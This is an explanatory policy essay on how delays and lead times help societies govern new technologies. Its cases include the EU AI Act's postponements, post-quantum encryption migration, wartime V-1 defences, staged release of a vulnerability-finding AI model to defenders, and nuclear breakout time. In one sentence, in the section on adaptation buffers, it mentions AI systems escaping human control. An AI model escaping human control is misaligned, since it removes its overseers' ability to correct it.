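The example assumes that people are equally hard to move however long they have used the technology. If they become harder to move over time, slower adoption could make the last case worse, because the first users would have had 16 years to organise their lives around the technology. Delay therefore helps when people learn about the technology faster than it becomes entrenched. A complete ban would work even better in the first case, because nobody would need to be moved, but in the other two cases people would never discover the harm.

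Discovering a technology's harms can require some use of it, but not wide use. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators for decades before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. The two chemists started from measurements of CFCs in the air, so the discovery depended on some use, but far fewer refrigerators and spray cans would have been enough. Slower adoption would probably have left fewer of them to replace once the danger was known.

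### The pacing problem

Even when people know what is wrong, the law may take decades to change. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, call this the *pacing problem*. One of their examples is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law against food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Carcinogens seemed rare at the time, but scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a suspected carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the law, and Congress did not change it until 1996.

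Marchant and colleagues give two reasons for the lag. One is that legislators often write laws as if circumstances won't change. For example, in 1990 Congress tied a scale of penalties for smog to the existing limit on ozone, even though it also required regulators to review that limit every five years. When regulators changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

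The other reason is that institutions are slow. A legislature can deal with only a few issues each session, and often waits for a disaster before it acts. American agencies must complete more and more analysis before they can issue a rule. Courts follow precedent and hear appeals, so in 2001 an appeals court was judging what Microsoft had done six years earlier. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because people need laws to be stable.

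Passing laws faster would not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because lawmakers would still not know early on what rules to write. The pacing problem is that lawmaking lags behind technology, and it would exist even if everybody understood the technology perfectly. Delaying a technology can help with both problems, but it helps with the pacing problem only if lawmakers use the time to make rules. If they act only after a disaster, a delay may postpone both the disaster and the law.

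Marchant's evidence is mostly cases like these and complaints from experts. It shows that law often lags, but not how often or whether the lag is getting worse. The law can also move too early. American courts had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before researchers had collected adequate data.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test because it was an early attempt to regulate a quickly changing technology. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams.

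| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
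| 2 December 2027 | New start of most high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus set the new dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties will now start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

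ChatGPT caused a problem closer to Collingridge's dilemma. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act classified AI by its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Negotiators had to add separate rules for such models after the technology had reached the public.

The postponement of the high-risk duties is a clearer example of the pacing problem. The Commission had known since 2021 which uses it wanted to regulate, but it proposed postponing the duties, mainly because the technical standards that would show firms how to comply were not ready. That concern was reasonable, since firms would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But firms could still sell high-risk systems in the meantime. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

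The amendment postponed the rules without delaying the technology, so it added to entrenchment. The firms that will have to comply gained from the extra time. Delaying the technology would have changed their incentive. If they could not sell new high-risk systems until the standards were ready, they would have lost money every month the standards were late.

Parts of the Act stayed on schedule, including the rules for general-purpose models. The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which applied within about four months. Lawmakers can evidently move fast when a harm is specific and few people defend it.

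### Slow the technology, speed up the rules, or make it reversible?

The earlier example can show how these responses differ. Suppose that after people discover the harm, the government takes another five years to pass a law requiring everyone to switch, and adoption continues in the meantime. The table gives the total cost of switching people once the law takes effect.

| Response | If research reveals the harm in year 8 | If the harm appears at 8 million users |
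|---|---|---|
| None | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Halve the rate of adoption | $6.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Pass the law in one year | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Cut the cost of moving each person to $200 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

Slower adoption reduces the number of people using a technology both before people discover its harm and while lawmakers respond. Faster lawmaking can only limit further adoption after the discovery. Making the technology easier to abandon helps however people discover the harm, even if lawmakers are slow.

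The $200 is an assumption, and flexibility usually costs something. If flexibility added $100 per user at the start and saved $800 per user when the technology proved harmful, it would be worth buying only if the chance of harm were above one in eight. Flexibility also doesn't help people who have already suffered permanent harm. When harm is irreversible, preventing exposure matters more than lowering the cost of switching, so the case for slowing the technology is stronger.

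Marchant thinks governments are very unlikely to slow technologies with large economic or military value, and concentrates on speeding up rulemaking. Agencies could issue uncontroversial rules without the usual consultation, and withdraw them if many people object. Legislators could set up independent bodies to adjust the details, or write laws that expire unless renewed. In 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, partly because an expiry date would stop either side from clinging to the status quo.

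Regular reviews can make rules more flexible, but they also give firms a reason to resist. In 1990, California told carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles in the 1998 model year, and planned to review the programme every two years. The reviews let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build. They also led to repeated delays, made the rules hard to predict and encouraged firms to act strategically.

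Releasing a technology in reversible stages combines elements of all three responses. As in the capped rollout described earlier, the regulator raises the limit on users as results come in, but it also requires a plan for withdrawing the technology. The early stages may miss a harm that appears only with eight million users, so the developer has to keep withdrawal practical in the later stages too. That is difficult because each successful stage gives more people a reason to keep the technology.

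### Does the dilemma exaggerate?

People often have some warning of a technology's harms. When General Motors proposed adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, alarmed scientists urged the US government to investigate, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. He predicted that conditions would worsen only gradually, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

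Sales of leaded petrol were paused in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied garage workers and drivers. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted research to continue, and sales resumed. Its study was far too short to reveal harm that built up over years. The industry paid for much of the later research, including that of Robert Kehoe, who became the leading authority on lead.

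Collingridge used Kehoe's findings, which led to a wrong limit for safe exposure, to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. The warnings of the 1920s are weaker evidence against the dilemma than they seem, because people had reason to worry but lacked the evidence to win the argument, and the delay was not long or independent enough to produce it. Strong evidence that ordinary traffic fumes affected children did not appear until 1979, when Herbert Needleman began publishing results from thousands of milk teeth. Mike Sutton writes in Chemistry World that children in areas with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as those in leafy suburbs, and that the more exposed children scored four points lower on IQ tests.

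*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the more general criticism that a new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators don't need decades of study before they can regulate a new kind of engine that emits a known pollutant. According to the article, nearly all the hardest environmental problems of the past half century involved newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as the effect of CFCs on ozone. Harms that depend on how people respond to a technology are also hard to foresee, and the article gives smartphones as an example. It puts AI among the technologies that are too varied and loosely defined to regulate as one thing.

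This suggests delaying technologies selectively. If the mechanism of harm is familiar, a government can regulate straight away and has less to gain from waiting. If the mechanism is unknown but researchers could find it in a laboratory, a delay is much more useful.

Changing a technology late is also easier than the dilemma suggests. Coal-fired power stations were deeply entrenched, yet the article reports that tighter controls cut the estimated deaths they cause in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Leaded petrol was eventually phased out too, partly because catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, stop working if the fuel contains lead. Fuel companies still fought hard to keep lead, according to Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol*, but carmakers now needed unleaded petrol for the converters to work.

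Collingridge said late control was costly and slow, not impossible, and these cases are consistent with that. Tens of thousands of people died before the controls on coal were adequate. The law review article accepts that regulating late works only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible damage.

Nuclear power is a harder case for Collingridge, who thought it showed his dilemma especially clearly. The article argues that nuclear power has been very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection, even though they couldn't calculate every risk. That is good evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology before they fully understand it, but weaker evidence against his advice, since a safe power station can still be a very expensive mistake if nobody needs the electricity.

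Liebert and Schmidt object that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that he imagined governments controlling technology from the outside. Researchers now often have a practical purpose in mind from the start, so people can discuss that purpose before they know the consequences. This helps when the purpose is the problem, as with a weapon, but not when the harm is unintended, as it was when lead in petrol harmed children.

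Genus and Stirling also warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies. He did write that people ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with urgent problems such as climate change, which may need large, fast changes. Small steps may add up too slowly. The criteria seem more useful for comparing options than for vetoing them. If two ways of generating clean electricity are about equally good, planners should prefer the one that is easier to abandon, but they should not keep burning coal just because neither is perfectly reversible.

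## How much warning do defenders need before a new means of attack arrives?

Defenders need enough warning to build a defence and then install it. If building takes *B* years, installing takes *I* years, and attackers will have the new weapon in *T* years, defenders will be ready in time if

*B* + *I* ≤ *T*

*T* is the *defensive lead time*, counted from when defenders learn that the attack is coming. In the earlier example, the attack arrived in year 10 and the defence in year 12, so the defenders were two years short.

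Installing a defence often takes longer than inventing it. Suppose a new protection for hospital computers takes one year to build and four years to install at a steady rate, and attackers will be ready in three years. Half the hospitals will still be unprotected, and the average exposure across all hospitals will be six months. If attackers are ready one year later, only a quarter of the hospitals will be unprotected, and the average exposure falls to about six weeks. A second year of delay removes those six weeks. The first year of delay therefore prevents three times as much exposure as the second, because it shortens the wait for many more hospitals.

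This assumes that attackers can harm only the hospitals they break into. If one unprotected hospital gives them a way into all the others, defenders get little benefit until they have protected every hospital.

### Encryption and quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that organisations must switch to new encryption before anyone builds such a computer, and even earlier if their data must stay secret for a long time. Attackers can copy encrypted data today, store it, and read it once they have the computer.

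Mosca's inequality turns this into a test. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years it will take to migrate to new encryption, and *Z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. An organisation is in trouble if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

An online demonstration by systemslibrarian considers a hospital whose medical records must stay secret for 30 years. Migrating to new encryption takes five years, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The last records the hospital sends under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 35, but attackers who copied them can read them from year 15, 20 years too early. Even if the hospital migrated tomorrow, attackers who copied the records it sent today could read them for the last 15 years of the secrecy period.

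The next table also shows what happens if the computer arrives in three years.

| Information | Years it must stay secret | Years to migrate | Computer in 15 years | Computer in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | 0 | 5 | 10 years to spare | 2 years short |
| Payment card details | 4 | 5 | 6 years to spare | 6 years short |
| Medical records | 30 | 5 | 20 years short | 32 years short |

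Most official deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed discouraging the most common kinds of public-key encryption after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in 2025 to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under the European Union's road map, high-risk systems should be moved by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035.

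Nobody knows whether that is soon enough. In a 2024 survey by the Global Risk Institute, experts on average put the chance of a code-breaking machine arriving within ten years at between 19 and 34 percent. Since then, researchers have greatly reduced their estimates of how large the machine needs to be, and Google and Cloudflare, which both run a large part of the internet's infrastructure, now aim to finish their migrations by 2029. A careful company would want to finish before the danger is likely, so these targets aren't forecasts. But if the companies are right to plan for 2029, a government that finishes in 2035 could be six years late.

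Both companies have also moved digital signatures ahead of secrecy in their plans. Signatures prove that a software update or a website is genuine, and an attacker who could forge them could pass off malicious software as an official update. Stored data doesn't matter for signatures, so *X* is zero and defenders only have to migrate before the computer arrives. This is hard for satellites, power grids and vehicles, where the old encryption may be built into chips that stay in use for 20 years.

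### The V-1 flying bomb

Britain had several months' specific warning of the German V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a large explosive charge. In April 1943, after intelligence reports about long-range weapons, the government appointed a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, to investigate them. In August the Royal Air Force bombed the German research station at Peenemünde, though mainly to disrupt work on the rocket that became the V-2. French agents then reported that strange ramps were being built across northern France, many of them pointing at London. Around the start of December, the photographic interpreter Constance Babington Smith found a tiny aircraft on a similar ramp at Peenemünde, so Britain now knew what the weapon was and where it would come from.

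The first flying bombs landed on 13 June 1944, about six and a half months later. The Germans had hoped to start around the end of 1943. From December, Allied bombers wrecked most of the original launching sites, which delayed the attack by three or four months, according to post-war estimates. The Germans had other problems too, including design faults and an earlier raid on Kassel that disrupted the factory making the bombs.

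Britain used part of this time to plan a defence of fighters, guns and barrage balloons, but its best equipment came late. An American radar that tracked targets automatically, together with a device that calculated where to aim, reached the gunners in numbers only around the time the attack began. Proximity fuses, which explode a shell when it passes near its target, followed in July. The guns also stood inland at first, where they and the fighters got in each other's way. In mid-July commanders moved hundreds of guns to the coast within a few days, which gave the gunners a clear field of fire over the sea.

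The results improved every week, by Anti-Aircraft Command's count:

| Week after the move | Share of bombs entering the coastal gun belt that the guns shot down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 7 | 74% |

The defences, including fighters and balloons, destroyed roughly four in ten of the approaching bombs before the move and six in ten afterwards. On 28 August about a hundred bombs approached and only four reached London. Allied armies overran the launch sites in France a few days later. By the end of the war V-1s had killed more than 6,000 people in Britain.

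Britain needed more than eight months after recognising the weapon to prepare its defence, if we count the defence as ready in the second half of August. It had six and a half, which was about two months too few. If bombing had not delayed the attack, Britain would have been five or six months short, and flying bombs would have been falling on southern England while the Allies prepared to invade France. General Eisenhower wrote afterwards that the invasion might have been impossible if the Germans had had these weapons six months earlier.

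Even with more warning, the gunners would not have achieved a 74 percent success rate on the first day, because they improved partly by practising on real flying bombs. Securing the delay also took bombers away from other targets and killed many aircrew.

### Holding back "Window"

Britain also delayed using one of its own means of attack, called Window, which was strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. It was ready in the spring of 1942, but Bomber Command did not use it until July 1943.

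Fighter Command and some of the government's scientific advisers feared that the Germans would immediately copy Window, foil strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, and use it against British radar, which was just as vulnerable. The Germans had already tested the same idea and kept it secret for fear that the British would copy it.

When Bomber Command first used Window, against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent. It had lost about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city, and at that rate it would have lost about 47 aircraft that night. Critics of the delay think that using Window in 1942 would have saved hundreds of bombers and their crews.

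That number is hard to establish, because the advantage didn't last. German night fighters changed their tactics and radar, and British losses were severe again by the following winter. If Britain had introduced foil earlier, the Germans would have adapted earlier too, and Bomber Command had fewer aircraft to protect in 1942. The case for waiting was also reasonable at first, since the Luftwaffe was still raiding British cities and Britain had no radar that could cope with foil.

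But Britain began using foil in July 1943, months before night-fighter radar that could see through it began to enter service around the turn of 1944. The risk had fallen by then because Germany had few bombers left to spare for attacks on Britain. This had been true for some time, so the last few months of waiting are hard to justify. A country that holds back a weapon until its defences are ready should keep checking whether the enemy could still make much use of it.

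### Giving defenders an AI model first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave the model to selected defenders first, rather than releasing it to the public, because it expected other developers to have similar models before long.

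Anthropic's eleven launch partners were cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In October it replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

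The defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

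By 2 November the backlog was much larger. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without an outside check) | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
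| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. If they did all of this in the seven months since April, they were fixing about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take another four years at that rate. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many people have.

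The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 1,654 duplicates. It also reports that attackers are known to have exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws.

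Other maintainers were more impressed. In *Myths in R2Land*, the hobbyist pancake (2026) describes receiving one email with 372 reports about a program of over a million lines. None was an obvious false alarm. The project has one maintainer and a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

These figures leave out much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders cannot count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Companies can also assign paid staff to fix flaws. Anthropic reported that business customers using one of its public models had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they were repairing their own code.

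The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start was as large as Anthropic suggested. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the last point, attackers could already have been using other models to find flaws about as well. But Mozilla's results suggest a real improvement, and according to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

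### The cost of hurrying

Defenders who are short of time can install fixes with less testing, but the fixes may then break things. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, Apple's online services, Workday, Chase, United Airlines and the classified network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages, and an aviation fault grounded flights across the United States. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that every company and agency involved denied being hacked, and that most had been making an upgrade or fix that went wrong.

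How much of this came from AI is uncertain. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress they had been trying to close gaps found by AI models. It also quotes the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth, who argued that AI has tripled the pace of finding flaws since last year, and that the resulting "enormous pressure to compress patching windows" makes fixes more likely to break things. This explanation is plausible, but the report that supports it rests on only three anonymous sources.

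In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime if people are careless. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle because many of their computer systems are old and were not designed for today's threats. More warning would let businesses test fixes properly and replace some of those systems.

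### How long is the head start?

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a model as capable as the defenders' own, without effective safeguards. The clearest sign of this is the release of an open-weight model that capable, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

Defenders had four to five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of comparable models. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Many of Anthropic's partners had a little longer to prepare, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

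Several groups estimate the lag more generally:

- AISI put it at four to seven months for cyberattacks in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held since.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares scores across cybersecurity tests for the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, published the finding in October.
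- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's figure of 93 days slightly overstates the warning that defenders got, because it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. All these lags start from a model's public release, so defenders can get more time if a company lets them use a model earlier.

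A head start of four to seven months is short given how long defenders normally take to fix a flaw and get the fix installed. By convention, researchers who find a flaw give the maintainers up to 90 days to fix it before publishing it, and once a fix is ready, they wait about another 45 days for people to install it. If the fix arrives near the end of the 90 days, the process takes about four and a half months, even if nobody is overloaded.

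### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. If testers saw an ability coming six months before the first model had it, and an open-weight model had it five months later, the buffer would last eleven months.

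Defenders can get more warning if developers hold back the spread of a capable model, as Anthropic did, or if researchers get better at predicting which abilities are coming. Better prediction gives defenders more time without delaying anything.

Toner supports short delays but opposes trying to prevent the spread of dangerous AI permanently. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Governments could control the material at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. A permanent ban would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

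Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or somebody finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. The argument also applies only to people misusing AI. The buffer offers little protection against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

### Pandemics

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed a similar strategy for engineered pandemics. He warned that within a decade tens of thousands of people might be able to get the information needed to cause one. Other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance in biotechnology within a year. Undergraduates can do so after about five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13.

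Esvelt thinks this apparently long lead time could end abruptly. In 2022 scientists knew of no virus that was likely to start a new pandemic, but some research projects aimed to find such viruses and publish them. Once a project published one, thousands of people would already have the skills to misuse it, and defenders would have to respond with whatever defenses they had already installed.

Vaccines fit badly into this timetable, because nobody can finish designing one until they know the virus. During COVID-19 the first authorised vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and distribution took much longer. Esvelt therefore recommends defences that work against almost any virus, so that governments can build and install them beforehand:

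- **Delay:** a treaty against identifying pandemic-capable viruses, insurance that makes researchers pay for catastrophic risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- **Detect:** routine genetic sequencing that would pick up anything spreading exponentially, including unknown viruses.
- **Defend:** reliable protective equipment for all essential workers, and overhead lights that kill airborne viruses and appear to be harmless to people.

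Esvelt expects the delay to do little harm, since it would restrict only a small area of biology. Some virologists would disagree, because they study dangerous viruses to recognise natural threats. The larger practical problem is that fitting lights in enough offices, schools and stations would take years, and governments would have to pay for them before anybody had been attacked. Without that spending, people would be about as vulnerable at the end of the delay as at the beginning.

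### When attackers gain more from the interval

Attackers can use a delay too. While Allied bombers were destroying the original V-1 sites, the Germans designed simpler ones that were quicker to build and harder to see from the air, and launched their attack from those. The delay was still worth having, because British defences improved more than the German launch sites did.

With encryption, a delay helps attackers if defenders respond by putting off their own preparations. Suppose the quantum computer in the medical example arrives five years later than expected, in year 20, and the hospital also postpones its migration by five years. The hospital is still 20 years short, but attackers can now collect ten years of records to decrypt later, instead of five.

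Publishing a software fix can help attackers before it helps users, because anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong, and people who have not yet installed it remain exposed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) reports that the AI model GLM-5.3 turned fixes into working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 worth of computing, before Mozilla had sent the fixes to users. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that keeping a flaw quiet until a fix is ready protects people less than it used to, because AI agents can work from small public clues.

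Suppose developers publish 100 fixes a month but users install only 80. Attackers then gain 20 more flaws each month that they can read about and still exploit. If AI raises the number of published fixes to 300 and users install 150, attackers gain 150 flaws a month, even though users install far more fixes than before. More time helps here only if users start installing fixes faster than developers publish them, for example through automatic updates. Until then, finding more flaws may improve security less than installing the fixes that already exist.

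## What does a longer nuclear breakout time buy?

Defenders can also get more warning if a weapon takes longer to build. For nuclear weapons, governments often measure this with *breakout time*, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. In 2015 Iran accepted limits that lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The extra months were useful only if other governments would notice a breakout early and could respond.

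### How to estimate breakout time

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually to less than 5 percent for power stations and to about 90 percent for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

Breakout time depends on how much uranium a bomb needs, how much work it takes to enrich that uranium, how much of that work the state's centrifuges can do in a year, and how much enriched uranium the state already has. Most estimates assume a bomb needs 25 kg, a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that experienced nuclear states have used less, but that Iran would probably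 need at least 25 kg because manufacturing wastes some.

Analysts measure the work in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, wrote for the Washington Institute in 2015 that producing one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The US government reportedly estimated that Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, the IR-1, does between 0.9 and 1.0 SWU a year. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, so at the lower figure the breakout time is

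5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

If each IR-1 centrifuge does 1.0 separative work unit (SWU) a year, the breakout time is just under 12 months. Iran used a figure of 0.66 SWU, according to the Washington Institute, which would make the breakout time 18 months. The number of centrifuges matters just as much. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives a breakout time of 6.8 months for the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015. Newer models do an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, so a thousand of them could replace several thousand IR-1s.

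A stock of enriched uranium can shorten the time much more. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has four, and uranium enriched to 60 percent has less than one. Enrichment removes those other atoms, so most of the work comes at the beginning. Reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent.

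| Starting material | Work already done | Time left for 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 13 months |
| 20% enriched | About 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% enriched | About 99% | 4 days |

These times assume that the state has enough starting material and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges. Real estimates also have to allow for breakdowns, so they vary a good deal even when analysts agree about what a country has.

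### What the 2015 agreement changed

In 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, almost enough for one bomb if enriched further. Its breakout time was two or three months. Under an interim deal reached that November, Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted or converted that stock.

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. Iran accepted limits and closer inspection, and in return the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. These were the main limits on enrichment:

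| Limit | Duration | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level | 15 years | January 2031 |

Iran also agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor so that it would produce very little plutonium, the other material used in bombs.

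Limits on centrifuges and on uranium stocks can partly replace each other. As Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains, negotiators could have kept the same breakout time by allowing Iran more uranium and fewer centrifuges. But they needed to limit both, because with a large stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, the permitted centrifuges could have produced enough material for a bomb in weeks.

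One dispute was about the roughly 14,000 centrifuges that Iran could keep in storage as spares. The political scientist Alan Kuperman thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them there during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but replies that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time, and that the US government took this into account.

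Breakout time depends heavily on how fast Iran could reinstall its spare centrifuges. If all 19,000 centrifuges ran from the first day at 1 SWU a year each, Iran would need only about three months. If it took a year to install the spares at a steady rate, it would need almost seven months. The official figure of a year therefore depended on Iran reinstalling them more slowly than that, or on each centrifuge producing less than 1 SWU a year.

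### Noticing a breakout in time

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", according to an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service report. If a breakout takes *B* months, other governments notice it after *D* months, and they need *R* months to respond, they can stop it if

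*B* − *D* ≥ *R*

Suppose governments need six months to agree on a response, try diplomacy and prepare to use force if it fails. If inspectors notice a 12-month breakout after one month, governments have 11 months left, but if nobody notices for eight months, they have only four, which is too few. Detecting the breakout after one month instead of eight would therefore give them seven more months, almost as much as the agreement added to the breakout time.

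Better inspection cannot make up for a very short breakout time, though. If producing the material for a bomb takes one week, governments have at most a week to respond, even if they find out immediately. If inspectors visit once a month, lengthening the breakout time from one week to three barely helps, because the state could still finish between visits.

A long breakout time can also deter a breakout, because a government that expects others to catch and stop it has less reason to try.

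The time needed to build a nuclear weapon depends on more than how quickly a country can produce the uranium. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for the other steps, and that it could do them while it was producing the uranium. The weapon would therefore take about a year even if Iran could produce the uranium in a week.

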